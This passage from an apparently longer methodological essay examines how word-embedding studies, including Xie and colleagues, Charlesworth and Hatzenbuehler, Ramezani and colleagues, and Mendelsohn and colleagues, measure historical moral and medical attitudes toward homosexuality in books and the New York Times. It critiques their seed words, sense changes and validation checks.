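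The *New York Times* list doesn't show that illness words had receded by 1986, because they may never have been among the newspaper's top ten neighbours. It also doesn't rule out a medical framing in 1986. Words like "treatment" and "cure" are more likely to appear near "homosexual" than to be used in the same way, so they could be common in an article and still be missing from the list.

Counting collocates, the words that appear near a term, is a more direct test. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, applied a "pathologization index" from an earlier study by Baes and others to the terms "mental health" and "mental illness". The index is the percentage of collocates within five places of the term in a given year that belong to a list of 17 words, including "diagnosis", "disorder", "cure",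 "sick" and "symptom". If "homosexual" had 2,000 collocates in one year and 120 of them were on the list, its index would be 6%. A researcher could track the index year by year through the 1970s and compare medical journals with newspapers.

Even this index could change for reasons other than attitudes. Denials such as Hooker's raise it as much as assertions do, so it might well have risen during the dispute of the early 1970s. In the 1980s, many articles mentioned homosexuality and disease together because of AIDS. An influx of medical books could also move "homosexual" toward illness words even if no author's opinion had changed. Hamilton and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for the most-changed words in all of Google Books. Scientific terms filled the list because the corpus had come to include different kinds of books, so the researchers switched to fiction.

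### A change of meaning is not a change of attitude

Suppose researchers score "gay" from −1 for bad to 1 for good by comparing its vector with those of seed words. Again with invented numbers, suppose the cheerful sense scores 0.6 and the homosexual sense −0.3 in every decade, and the word's overall score is the average of the two, weighted by use. If the share of uses that refer to homosexuality rises from 5% to 90%, the overall score falls from about 0.56 to −0.21, although attitudes toward gay people have not changed. Even if writers became kinder over that time, so that the homosexual sense rose to −0.1, the overall score would still fall, to −0.03. Real vectors mix a word's senses in much the same way, though not as exact averages.

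The central difficulty in using "gay" to study attitudes is that its early score reflects cheerfulness and its later score reflects a group of people, so the difference between them does not measure anything useful. The neighbour measure in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?* does not solve this, because the "cultural shift" it detects for "gay" is the word acquiring a new referent. A fall in the score for "gay" after 1950 is therefore not evidence of growing hostility.

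A word can also pick up bad associations while keeping its meaning. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the example of "sleep", which acquired more negative associations between the 1960s and the 1990s because of writing about sleep disorders, not because people had come to dislike sleep. Similarly, reports of assaults on gay men might put a label for them near "violence" and "victim", even if the reporters were sympathetic.

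A label's neighbours can also change completely while the attitude behind them stays the same. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, describe how writers replace one insulting trait with another, so that a group might be "lazy" in 1900 and "ugly" in 2000. If "immoral" replaced "sick" among the neighbours of "homosexual", the change in words would look large, but readers might be no more tolerant.

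Embeddings measure social attitudes better when a label keeps the same referent. According to *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), which reviews this research, historical surveys of gender stereotypes support the changes that researchers found in embeddings. Words such as "woman" and "man" referred to much the same people throughout. This agreement is a reason to take embeddings seriously, but it doesn't show that they work for a word whose referent changed.

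### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use several labels, so that a change in any one matters less. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler did this for 58 stigmatised groups in books from 1900 to 2000, with lists of labels taken from historical thesauruses. For each group and decade, they found the ten closest traits from a list of 414 and averaged the traits' scores for how positive or negative they were. Taken together, the groups' stereotypes stayed about equally negative throughout the century. The result also held in COHA, and when they represented a sample of the groups by only their four most central and frequent labels.

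They also ran a regression that controlled for changes in the labels' meanings, naming "gay" as an example, for the groups where they had the data. This makes it less likely that shifting labels explain the overall trend, but it cannot isolate attitudes toward gay people in particular. Averaging also has a drawback, because it combines a clinical term, a slur and a name that people chose for themselves, which differ in tone and in who uses them. In the *New York Times*, for example, "homosexual" became more closely associated with immorality than "gay". If the common labels change from decade to decade, the average may reflect that change as well as any change in attitude.

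Another remedy is to use a fixed description, such as "sexual relations between men", whose meaning changes less than a label's. Researchers can treat the phrase as a single unit during training or average the vectors of its words. But phrases are much rarer than single words, and one that sounds neutral now may hardly occur in old text. Period phrases such as "unnatural offences" are more common but contain a judgment. Averaging the word vectors brings back the problem of mixed meanings, since most uses of "relations" and "men" have nothing to do with sex.

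Contextual embeddings address the mixing of senses by giving every occurrence of a word its own vector, calculated from the surrounding text. A researcher can then group the uses of "gay" by sense and score only those that refer to homosexuality. Baes and colleagues use a related model, which produces a vector for each sentence, to measure how varied a term's contexts are. They sample up to 50 sentences from each five-year period and repeat the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

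This is the best of the three remedies for a word like "gay", but it needs whole sentences, and Google's public data offers only short fragments of its books. Most ready-made models were also trained on recent text, so they may assign a present-day sense to a word in an old sentence. Someone has to check the groupings by hand, and some sentences will still be ambiguous, particularly where a writer intended a double meaning. Separating the senses also doesn't solve the problem with "sleep", because the same sense can acquire new associations with no change in attitude.

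### Rare words in early decades

All of these methods need enough examples of each word. Hamilton and colleagues discarded words with fewer than 500 occurrences in a period of Google Books, or fewer than 100 in COHA. COHA averages about 20 million words per decade, so a word has to appear there roughly five times per million to get a vector. "Homosexual" may well have been rarer than that for several decades after it entered English, given how carefully newspapers avoided it. Even "mental illness" was too rare in Baes and colleagues' general-English corpus before 1990, so they left out those years.

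Lowering the minimum would give rare words vectors, but unreliable ones. A few medical books could supply most of the uses of "homosexual" in an early decade, and adding another edition of one of them could change the word's neighbours. Hamilton and colleagues also start each decade's word2vec training from the previous decade's vectors. Training adjusts a rare word's vector only a few times, so it may still largely reflect the previous decade.

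Researchers can check how stable word embeddings are by training on the same text several times. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) does this with historical newspapers, comparing each word's 20 nearest neighbours across five runs. It uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If two lists of 20 share ten words, the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. A researcher who published only one of those lists would report ten neighbours that the other run did not produce. Larger corpora generally give more stable vectors, according to the review of earlier work in *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022).

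A word can appear to move between decades by chance, and repeated runs do not show how much. Hamilton and colleagues found that rarer words changed faster, which might be a fact about language or partly a result of noisier vectors. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes a test to separate these explanations, which involves training on 32 versions of COHA with the texts shuffled across decades. Shuffling removes real historical change, so any movement that remains is noise. The same test would suit "homosexual", whose shift from the 1920s to the 1930s would count as evidence of real change only if it were clearly larger than its shifts between shuffled decades.

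In a corpus that ends in 1973, vectors for "homosexual" are probably most reliable for the last two or three decades, when the word was more common in print. Claims about its neighbours in 1900 or 1910 deserve much less confidence, even when the corpus has billions of words.

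## How moral judgment is scored in old text

Once researchers have a vector for each word in each decade, they can estimate how writers judged what a word names by measuring how close its vector is to those of words with known moral meaning. Three teams have done this for a century or more of English text, but none set out to study homosexuality. It appears as a test word in one study, as one of 58 groups in another, and hardly at all in the third, so comparing their results with opinion polls requires care.

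### Seed words, centres and distances

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2019) takes its seed words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which psychologists compiled on the theory that moral judgment rests on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each concern has an opposing vice, such as harm for care and degradation for sanctity, which makes ten categories. Bentham's "filthiness" and "perverted taste" would fall most naturally under degradation.

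The researchers score every word at three levels. For moral relevance, they compare the word with all the moral seed words together and with a set of neutral words. For polarity, they compare it with the virtues and the vices. At the finest level, they compare it with all ten categories.

The calculation is the same each time. The researchers average the vectors of a category's seed words to get one centre point, measure the straight-line distance from the word to each centre, and convert the distances into probabilities:

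$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{-\|q-\mu_c\|}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\|q-\mu_k\|}}$$

Here q is the word's vector, μ_c is the centre of category c, and the sum runs over all categories at that level. The nearer a category's centre is to q, the higher that category's probability.

A word that lies 1.20 units from the positive centre and 1.24 from the negative one has a 0.51 probability of being positive. Real words show similarly small differences. When Xie and colleagues scored eight topics for comparison with a survey, all the probabilities were close to 0.5, most within two percentage points. A score of 0.51 means that the word is slightly closer to the positive centre, not that 51% of writers approved of something. The scores are useful for ranking words and for following one word over time. The researchers plot them as log odds, which for two categories equal the difference between the two distances,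 or 0.04 in this example.

The seed words have their own vectors in each decade, so the centres move as usage changes. Because every distance is between vectors from the same decade, the decades don't need to be aligned.

### Checks against human judgment

Xie and colleagues first tested whether the method could put a seed word back into its own category, using vectors from Google Books and from the smaller, genre-balanced COHA. The table gives the share of seed words it classified correctly.

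| Level | Chance | Google Books, 1990s | COHA, 1990s | Google Books, average for 1800–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 50% | 84% | 78% | 82% |
| Polarity | 50% | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Ten categories | 10% | 59% | 40% | 64% |

The method does far better than chance, and about as well on text spanning two centuries as on text from the 1990s. The researchers could not run the long historical test on COHA because some categories had no seed words with vectors in its earliest decades.

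They then compared polarity with people's ratings from the 2010s of how pleasant or unpleasant thousands of words were. The correlation was 0.43 for Google Books, across 12,293 words, and 0.38 for COHA. At 0.43, the ratings account for less than a fifth of the variation in the scores. The researchers had not expected a perfect match, since a word like "dessert" is pleasant without being moral. Afterward they used only the Google Books vectors, which had done better on both tests.

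Only the last check includes homosexuality. It uses a 2013 Pew Research Center survey that asked people in 40 countries whether each of eight topics was morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. The other seven topics were abortion, alcohol, contraceptives, divorce, extramarital affairs, gambling and premarital sex. Polarity scores from the 1990s vectors had a correlation of 0.48 with the share of people who answered "acceptable" and 0.43 with the share who answered "not a moral issue".

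With only eight topics, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so either result could easily be chance. The comparison also matches English-language books of the 1990s with people in 40 countries two decades later. It was reasonable to try, but it gives almost no assurance that the method measures attitudes to homosexuality in particular.

### The trajectory of "gay"

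The supplement to the paper tracks the word "gay" from 1800 to 1999. The word's moral relevance rose by 0.000218 per year in log odds (p < 0.05), which over two centuries comes to about 0.044, or roughly one percentage point of probability. The moral relevance of "abortion" rose nearly twice as fast, the fastest rise of any noun in the main study. The polarity of "gay" has no significant trend (slope 0.0000422, p = 0.23).

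Xie and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in the meaning of "gay", which they note once meant "skittish/spirited" and acquired its homosexual sense in the 1930s. They describe this as a shift to "a subject of more controversy" and do not claim that attitudes to gay people changed. This reading is sensible, because a word for homosexuality is much more likely to appear in moral argument than a word for cheerfulness. The new sense could account for the whole rise. A trajectory for "homosexuality" would be better evidence about attitudes, because that word still refers to the same thing, but Xie and colleagues do not plot one in the paper or its supplement.

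The flat polarity is harder to interpret. It doesn't show that books were no more hostile to gay people in the 1990s than in earlier decades, because for most of the period the score mainly reflects the "cheerful" sense of "gay". If the homosexual sense had much worse associations, polarity should have dropped near the end, but a straight line fitted to 20 decades would understate such a drop. If polarity stayed level for 18 decades and then fell for the last two, the fitted line would decline by only about half as much.

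The old, cheerful sense of "gay" also shifted, since "cheerfulness" is among the ten nouns in the main study that moved fastest toward negative polarity. The flat line for "gay" may therefore combine several changes that cancel out, so it supports no conclusion about attitudes.

### Fifty-eight groups in a century of books

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler score groups of people by the ten traits closest to each group's labels in each decade from 1900 to 2000. They started with an established list of 93 stigmatised identities and conditions. Merging those that single words cannot distinguish, such as current and past breast cancer, and dropping those without usable labels in every decade left 58.

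The score for a trait such as "helpless" measures how close the word is to reliably positive and reliably negative words in the same decade, so it can change over time. In an illustration of the method, "adventurous" goes from 0.05 in 1900 to −0.02 in 2000. A group's score is the average for its ten traits. Homeless people scored −0.10 in 1900, when their traits included "helpless" and "disorderly", and −0.11 in 1950, when they included "careless" and "cruel".

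The researchers fitted a model that gave each group its own starting point and slope. The average slope was −0.0030, with a 95% interval from −0.0042 to −0.0017. The interval excludes zero, so stereotypes became very slightly more negative. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler treat this as no meaningful change because the whole interval falls within one-tenth of a standard deviation of zero, which researchers conventionally regard as too small to matter.

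They propose two mechanisms for this persistence. In the first, "reproducibility", a group's stereotype stays about equally negative, although its content may change. They found this pattern in 33 groups. Thirteen kept much the same traits. Mute people, for example, remained associated with "silent" and "dull". Ten acquired new traits with a similar overall meaning, and another ten acquired traits that were negative in a different way. The traits associated with criminals, for example, changed from "harsh" and "cruel" to "inept" and "immature".

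The other mechanism is "replacement", in which hostility passes from one group to another. Their historical example is the Great Migration of 1915–1930, when negativity toward Black Americans in the northern United States grew while negativity toward European immigrants declined. They place the remaining 25 groups, including "Gay", under replacement.

The evidence for replacement, in which hostility passes from one group to another, is weak. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler assigned a group to this pattern whenever its slope differed reliably from zero, and all 25 of those slopes in their table are negative. Replacement would require some of these groups to become better regarded, and none reliably did. The researchers found only one case that suggested a transfer between groups with similar meanings. The stereotype of asexual people became more negative, but the slopes for the groups on the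 other side of the transfer, such as infertile people and atheists, were too small to distinguish from zero. They also looked for a transfer between "Gay" and "Transgender" and found none, with both slopes negative and nearly equal.

### What the "Gay" row contains

The slope for "Gay" is −0.0095, with an interval from −0.0132 to −0.0060. That is about three times the average and the fourth most negative of the 58. The table has no separate row for lesbians. These are the ten traits closest to the group at each end of the century:

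| Year | Traits |
|---|---|
| 1900 | spiteful, squeamish, jolly, curious, humorous, pompous, sentimental, bashful, touchy, clumsy |
| 2000 | lustful, bossy, spiteful, opinionated, argumentative, suave, easygoing, temperamental, disrespectful, fussy |

"Jolly" and "humorous" almost certainly come from the cheerful sense of "gay", and losing them would lower the score whatever authors thought of homosexuality. The change in this row therefore may not mean that books became more hostile to gay people during the century. "Jolly" still appears in the 1900 list, which suggests that averaging several labels for each group did not eliminate this problem.

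Many traits in the later list are also not specific to gay people. "Spiteful" is among the ten closest traits in 2000 for more than 20 groups, including gang members, deaf people and labourers. This is more likely because the word's vector lies close to many nouns for people than because English-language authors thought of all these groups as spiteful.

Only "lustful" resembles the moral condemnation common in older writing, and nothing on either list suggests illness. The researchers' list of 414 traits did include both kinds of words. "Immoral" appears for prostitutes in 1900, and "compulsive" and "antisocial" appear for alcoholics in 2000. The absence of words suggesting illness is weak evidence against a medical framing, because lists of nearest words can miss words that often appear beside a label.

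There are other reasons in the table to distrust the early decades. The steepest slope, −0.0132, is for people with HIV, a virus that scientists did not identify until the 1980s. Their closest traits in 1900 include "spiritual", "ethical" and "artistic", which must come from unrelated meanings of the labels available. The 1900 list for "Transgender", a word that did not yet exist, begins with "methodical" and "philosophical". Rows like these barely distort an average of 58 groups, but they show that it is risky to quote a single row as a history of one stigma.

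### Projecting present-day associations backwards

*Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) starts with word associations from living people. These come from Small World of Words, a project that showed participants a word and asked for the words that came to mind. It collected 100 responses for each of more than 12,000 words between 2011 and 2018.

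Ramezani and colleagues define a word's moral relevance as the share of its responses that appear on a list of 1,718 moral terms. Its moral polarity is

$$\text{polarity} = \frac{P-N}{2T} + \frac{1}{2}$$

where P is the number of morally positive responses, N the number of negative ones and T the total. If a word drew 100 responses, of which five were morally positive and 25 morally negative, its relevance would be 0.30 and its polarity 0.40. A word with equal numbers of each scores 0.50.

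Nobody can collect such responses from people in the 1850s, so the researchers trained a graph neural network to estimate them from text. The network estimates a value for each word partly from the words connected to it. For each decade, it uses information about which words tend to occur next to each other and the average of each word's contextual vectors, which the researchers obtained from BERT, a language model trained on recent text. They trained the network to predict the participants' scores from COHA's text of the 2000s, then applied it to earlier decades back to the 1850s. They also trained another version on the *New York Times* from 1987 to 2007.

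On words held out of training, the COHA estimates correlated with the human scores at 0.669 for relevance and 0.675 for polarity. Each correlation accounts for about 45% of the variation in the human scores, which is a good result for a task like this. Both figures are for the 2000s, though, the decade on which the network was trained.

For earlier periods, the researchers could only check whether the estimates agreed with what historians and psychologists would expect. Disease names scored as more morally relevant and more negative than random words, and participants in a war scored as more morally negative during it than in peacetime. The losing side also scored lower than the winning side, although the wartime differences were all small.

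Surveys play a minor part in the validation. The main text reports that increases in moral association correspond to growing public concern in survey data, with details in a supplement. The main text does not mention homosexuality. Its main examples are smoking, gambling and nuclear weapons, and the nearest topic is HIV, which had higher moral relevance in the *New York Times* in years when Republicans won the presidency. Readers can look for a particular word's trajectory in the researchers' published estimates, which cover more than 20,000 concepts, but the validation in the paper would not establish that a trajectory for "homosexual" was accurate.

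If illness words score as morally negative, a label for homosexuality that writers often used in clinical contexts could score as morally negative too. Moral polarity alone therefore cannot separate the medical framing from the moral one.

### Why the surveys and the books differ

The table sets the three studies side by side.

| Study | Text | What it scores | Result for homosexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
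| Xie and colleagues | Google Books, 1800–1999 | Closeness of words to moral seed words | "Gay" more morally relevant, with no significant trend in polarity |
| Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler | Google Books, 1900–2000, repeated with COHA | How positive or negative a group's closest traits are | "Gay" more negative, while the average for 58 groups is almost flat |
| Ramezani and colleagues | COHA, 1850s–2000s, and the *New York Times*, 1987–2007 | Estimated moral associations of words | None in the main text |

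None of them shows a fall in condemnation close to the one the General Social Survey has recorded since 1991. The dates explain part of this apparent conflict. Only about a third of the fall in "always wrong" answers between 1991 and 2022 had happened by 2000, so the study of books, which ends that year, can capture at most that third. It also fits one slope to the whole century, so a change in the 1990s has limited influence on the result.

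The average across 58 groups would be flat even if attitudes to gay people had improved a great deal. If the slope for "Gay" had been 0.0095 instead of −0.0095, the average slope would have moved from −0.0030 to about −0.0027, which is still negligible. The finding that stigma persisted in books is about stigmatised groups taken together, so it is not evidence that condemnation of homosexuality persisted.

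The survey and the book scores also measure different things. NORC's interviewers asked whether sex between two adults of the same sex was wrong, while the scores concern the personality traits that lie close to a group's labels. A person could answer "not wrong at all" and still think of gay men as fussy and temperamental, so moral condemnation could fall without an equal fall in unflattering stereotypes. An author could also condemn homosexual acts as sinful while writing warmly about the people who committed them.

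The survey samples American adults, while Google Books includes authors from other English-speaking countries and reprints of older works. Authors might change their views earlier or later than the public, and the corpus would not show which unless new writing could be separated from old. A fairer comparison would score descriptions of homosexuality in new writing from a single country, year by year from 1973 to the present.

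### Do present-day seed words distort old text?

The categories in all this work come from a theory of five moral concerns that psychologists developed in the 2000s. A critic could object that the scores measure how well old writing fits that theory. Blackstone's "crime against nature" assumes a natural order that people have a duty to obey. Sanctity is probably the closest of the five concerns, but it isn't quite the same idea. A past writer's main reason for condemning homosexuality might therefore receive a low score or end up in the wrong category.

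The list of words is modern, but their vectors come from the decade under study. If writers used "pure" differently in 1850, the centre for sanctity moves accordingly. Averaged over 1800 to 1999, the method put 64% of seed words in the right one of ten categories, slightly more than in the 1990s alone, so the groupings made sense in old text. These figures don't show that the groupings were complete, however. A word that Victorian moralists relied on has no effect on the centres if the dictionary leaves it out.

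Good and bad are easier to score than the ten moral categories. *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language* (2023) is an earlier study by a team that included Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler. In its supplement, the team explains that previous research had often scored old text with ratings from people in the 2010s, assuming that a trait was as good or bad 200 years ago as it is now. They warn that this risks underestimating how much stereotypes changed. They instead chose eight seed words whose use had changed little, including "good", "excellent", "bad" and "unpleasant", and scored each trait against these words within its decade.

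This is a strong reply, since "good" and "bad" are among the most stable words in English. But it doesn't address the choice of traits or the difference between judging something unpleasant and judging it morally wrong. The 414 traits used for the 58 groups come from a longer list in a 1987 paper on personality. Terms that hostile writers applied to homosexuals in the 1940s, such as "degenerate" or "perverted", could affect the scores only if they were among those 414.

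The objection is most serious for Ramezani and colleagues' method. Its target scores come from people in the 2010s, it uses modern ratings to decide which moral terms count as positive or negative, and BERT learned from recent text. Its score for 1950 is closer to an estimate of how people in the 2010s would react to a word if it were still used as it was in 1950. That may be a good guide for "murder", but it is much less reliable for homosexuality, because the moral associations of the same words may have changed since then.

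Researchers could also take seed words from the period, with "abominable" and "unnatural" at one end of the scale and "wholesome" and "manly" at the other. This would measure condemnation in the period's own terms, but it could be circular. If writers used "unnatural" mostly about sodomy, a high score would show only that they were using the standard phrase. Comparing results from both lists would show how much the scores depend on the choice of seed words. Period seed words probably work better for predicting what a period model would write, because the model learns its words for blame from the same text.

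## Moral disgust and the label "homosexual" in the New York Times

By the 1980s "gay" usually referred to homosexuality, so the word's older sense causes few problems in text from then on. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Julia Mendelsohn, Yulia Tsvetkov and Dan Jurafsky, 2020) measured how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from January 1986 to December 2015.

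The series begins more than twelve years after the American Psychiatric Association's vote, so it cannot show what changed in 1973. It also begins near a low point in public acceptance. The share of Americans who told Gallup that gay or lesbian relations between consenting adults should be legal was 43% in 1977, 32% in 1986 and 73% in 2019. Some improvement after 1986 is therefore unsurprising.

### Four components of dehumanisation

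Dehumanisation means perceiving or treating people as less than human. Mendelsohn and colleagues chose four processes that psychologists connect with it and that seemed likely to affect a writer's vocabulary: negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison to vermin. They collected 93,977 New York Times paragraphs containing at least one label from a list that included "gay", "lesbian", "transgender" and "intersex". They excluded arts coverage but kept opinion articles and quotations, because editors choose which of these to print. The scores therefore reflect the language of people quoted as well as that of the articles' writers. The researchers also scored the word "American" to detect general changes in the newspaper's style.

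The researchers measured negative evaluation in three ways. The simplest was to average the pleasantness of the words in each paragraph, using a list of 20,000 words that people had rated from 0 to 1. The raters had given "heterosexual" 0.561, "gay" 0.388 and "homosexual" 0.333, so the researchers removed the labels before scoring to keep the raters' prejudices out of the result.

Reports of violence lower this score regardless of the reporter's sympathies, so the second measure used a list of 900 verbs, each scored for the attitude it implies toward its subject and object. "Attack" scores −0.6 for the attacker and 0.23 for the victim. For the third measure, the researchers trained word embeddings on each year's newspaper, found the 500 words nearest to each label and averaged their pleasantness. They trained ten sets of embeddings per year and averaged the results to reduce the effect of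 chance.

Agency is a person's control over their own actions and decisions. Another list, of nearly 2,000 verbs, marks whether each verb gives its subject high agency, as "searched" does, or low agency, as "waited" does. The score is the share of verbs with high agency. The researchers also averaged the dominance ratings of the 500 nearest words, on a scale where "powerful" is high and "weak" is low. They acknowledged that dominance is closer to power over others than to control over oneself.

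To measure moral disgust, they averaged the vectors of more than 30 words and word stems for violations of sanctity, including "sin" and "pervert", and calculated how close each label's vector was to that average. They did the same for vermin with words such as "rats", "cockroaches" and "termites".

### Thirty years of scores

The table gives the direction of each trend from 1986 to 2015. "Better" means less dehumanising.

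| Component | Measure | All LGBTQ labels | "Gay" | "Homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | Pleasantness of the paragraph | Better | Better | Better |
| Negative evaluation | Attitude implied by verbs | Better | Better | Worse |
| Negative evaluation | Pleasantness of the 500 nearest words | Better | Better | Slightly worse |
| Denial of agency | Share of verbs with high agency | Worse | Worse | Worse |
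| Denial of agency | Dominance of the 500 nearest words | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Moral disgust | Distance from disgust words | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Vermin | Distance from vermin words | Better | Better | No clear change |

The trends are statistically reliable, but the changes are not always large. The attitude implied by verbs improved by 0.0014 a year for all LGBTQ labels together, or about 0.04 over the whole period, on a scale from −0.87 to 0.80. It improved by about a tenth as much for the label "American", so a general change of style does not explain the trend.

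"Homosexual" scored worse than "gay" on all seven measures. Over the full thirty years, its own scores worsened on some measures but not on others. The evidence for a decline after 2000 is more consistent. Between 2001 and 2015, the label moved closer to the disgust words (p < 0.05), and its nearest words became lower in dominance (p < 0.01). Paragraphs containing it may also have become less pleasant, though that trend could be chance (p = 0.078). The researchers also trained a regression model to predict a word's pleasantness from its vector. The predicted score for "homosexual" rose over the full thirty years but fell after 2000 (p < 0.01).

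The two measures of agency gave conflicting results. The share of verbs with high agency fell by about 23 percentage points for "homosexual" and 11 for "gay", if the yearly slopes are extended over the whole period. It also fell for "American", so part of the decline may be unrelated to homosexuality. Dominance, the second measure, rose for "gay". But when the researchers predicted dominance with a regression model, it fell for "gay", and the difference between "gay" and "homosexual" was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.21). They attribute this to the small size of the original differences, often under 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to the model, which accounted for only about a third of the variation in dominance ratings. That may be right, but the dominance results are still unreliable because they change under a reasonable alternative method.

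### Mistakes and odd years

Mendelsohn and colleagues read many of the extreme cases and published examples their methods had misjudged. In 1986 the newspaper reported a Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution did not protect private homosexual relations. The verb measure scored the sentence as strongly favourable because it did not account for the "not". A paragraph on how few politicians at a 2003 event clearly supported gay marriage scored as pleasant because of the words "supported" and "marriage". Words for family members also have high ratings for pleasantness ("mother" has 0.931), so a paragraph arguing that gay couples make inferior parents can score as pleasant too.

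News events account for several unusual years. The nearest words to "gay" were exceptionally unpleasant in 1999, after the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming. Words such as "homicidal" and "hatred" were among its 500 nearest words only in that year. The nearest words were unpleasant again in 2014, when the newspaper covered anti-gay laws and violence in Uganda and Russia. "Homosexual" had unusually pleasant neighbours in 1993, including "pledge", "readiness" and "inclusion", because of the debate over gay people in the armed forces. Much of the unpleasant vocabulary in 1999 and 2014 came from reports of cruelty to gay people. The researchers argue that constant association with violence could still harm the way readers see a group, though this would not mean that the newspaper was hostile.

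The list of disgust words includes words for disease, so an article about an epidemic can raise the disgust score even if it condemns nobody. The score fell fastest in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which the researchers attribute to declining attention to AIDS. The measure also cannot separate moral from medical framings of homosexuality, since "sick" and "sinner" count toward the same total.

### The check by human readers

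Earlier work had tested the lists of rated words and verbs, so the researchers used human readers to test only the four measures based on embeddings. For each measure, they picked 120 paragraphs, half from the most dehumanising end of the scale and half from the least. A third of the paragraphs mainly expressed the author's view, a third the view of someone quoted, and a third the view of someone described in the article. Three online workers in the United States rated each paragraph on a five-point scale for questions such as how far the person whose view it expressed considered gay people disgusting or repulsive.

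The workers' ratings agreed with the measures of negative evaluation, disgust and vermin (p < 0.0001 for each). For agency, their ratings did not differ significantly between the two ends of the scale (p = 0.19). The researchers suggest that dominance is a poor substitute for agency, and that the question was too hard because workers had to judge what one person believed about another group's ability to make decisions. Because the two trends conflict and the check failed, the study gives no usable evidence on agency.

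The success of the other three is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. It shows that the measures can tell extreme paragraphs apart, not that they can detect the small year-to-year shifts on which the trends depend. The vermin result needs particular caution because only three paragraphs in the collection explicitly mentioned the comparison, and all three criticised it.

The gap between the two ends was widest when workers rated the views of people described in an article, narrower for people quoted, and narrowest for authors. Much of the dehumanising language in the *New York Times* therefore seems to have come from reporting other people's opinions.

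### Why "homosexual" and "gay" came apart

The two words refer to nearly the same people, yet their nearest neighbours already differed in 1986 and later diverged further. The table lists the six nearest words to each, after the researchers removed names, rare words, other LGBTQ labels and forms of "heterosexual".

| Year | Nearest to "gay" | Nearest to "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | homophobia, women, feminist, vigilante, vigilantism, suffrage | premarital, abortion, sexual, sex, promiscuity, polygamy |
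| 2000 | interracial, openly, homophobia, unwed, ordination, premarital | premarital, openly, deviant, interracial, promiscuity, immoral |
| 2015 | interracial, sex, couples, Mormons, marriage, closeted | premarital, sexual, bestiality, pedophilia, adultery, infanticide |

A change in who used the word "homosexual" could produce the trend in the last column, even without growing hostility. Most newspapers wrote "homosexual" almost exclusively until the late 1980s. The *New York Times* began using "gay" outside quotations in 1987. By 2013 it allowed "homosexual" only for sexual activity or clinical orientation, and in other people's words. In 2014 the researchers found 3,669 paragraphs containing "gay" and 208 containing "homosexual".

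Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper refers to gay people 1,000 times in an early year, always as "homosexual", and that 300 of those references are hostile. Twenty years later it again refers to them 1,000 times, but only 150 references are hostile. Nearly all the friendly writers have changed words in the meantime, and many of the hostile ones have not:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Share hostile |
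|---|---|---|---|
| "Homosexual", early year | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| "Homosexual", later year | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| "Gay", later year | 50 | 800 | 6% |
| Both words, later year | 150 | 850 | 15% |

Hostility has halved, yet the older word, "homosexual", now has more than twice as large a share of its uses in hostile sentences. This can happen without anyone becoming more hostile.

A clinical word is especially likely to come to convey disapproval. GLAAD, an organisation that monitors media coverage of LGBTQ people, traces the offensiveness of "homosexual" to its use as a diagnosis. People who rejected the diagnosis had a reason to stop using the label, while those who still accepted it, or who condemned same-sex relations on religious grounds, did not. Later speakers increasingly heard the word from people who disapproved, and could learn the disapproval along with the word.

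The study does not follow individual writers, so it cannot show how much of the divergence came from people switching words. The newspaper's 2013 rule explains at most the last few years of a decline that began around 2000. Separate evidence indicates that the word itself affects readers. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by Smith, Murib and others, in which respondents who read about "homosexual rights" were less supportive than those who read about "gay and lesbian rights". The difference came mainly from people who scored high on authoritarianism.

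"Pedophilia" was the only psychiatric diagnosis among the ten words nearest to "homosexual" in 2015, and it is also a word for a crime. The others concerned sex, sin and crime, with "fornication" and "abhorrent" further down the list. Nearest words are a poor test for illness language, as the earlier studies showed, but this evidence suggests that the association that lasted in the *New York Times* was mainly moral, despite the word's clinical origin.

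The problem is smaller in old text because Kinsey and Hooker wrote "homosexual" in the 1950s, and so did the psychoanalysts they disagreed with. A score for that word reflects published writers generally in 1955 but a small and unusual group of uses in 2015, so comparing the two scores would underestimate how much attitudes had improved. Following only "gay" after 1986 would overestimate it. The combined score for all labels is therefore the safest of the three.

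### Medical framing in professional journals

Nobody appears to have published an embedding study that tracks the word "homosexual" in psychiatric or medical journals from before and after 1973, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest evidence is two counts of the questions psychologists asked.

Morin (1977), in *Heterosexual Bias in Psychological Research on Lesbianism and Male Homosexuality*, criticised the belief that heterosexuality is superior to homosexuality or more natural. He argued that researchers who regarded homosexuality as a valid way of life would ask different questions, and he sorted studies from 1967 to 1974 by the questions they asked. Watters (1986), in *Heterosexual Bias in Psychological Research on Lesbianism and Male Homosexuality (1979-1983)*, applied much the same categories to later abstracts to see whether the questions had changed. Morin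 found 170 questions in 139 studies, and Watters found 185 in 166. The yearly figures below are calculated from their percentages.

| Research question | 1967–1974 | 1979–1983 | Questions per year, 1967–1974 | Questions per year, 1979–1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment or diagnosis | 16% | 1% | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Causes | 30% | 15% | 6.4 | 5.6 |
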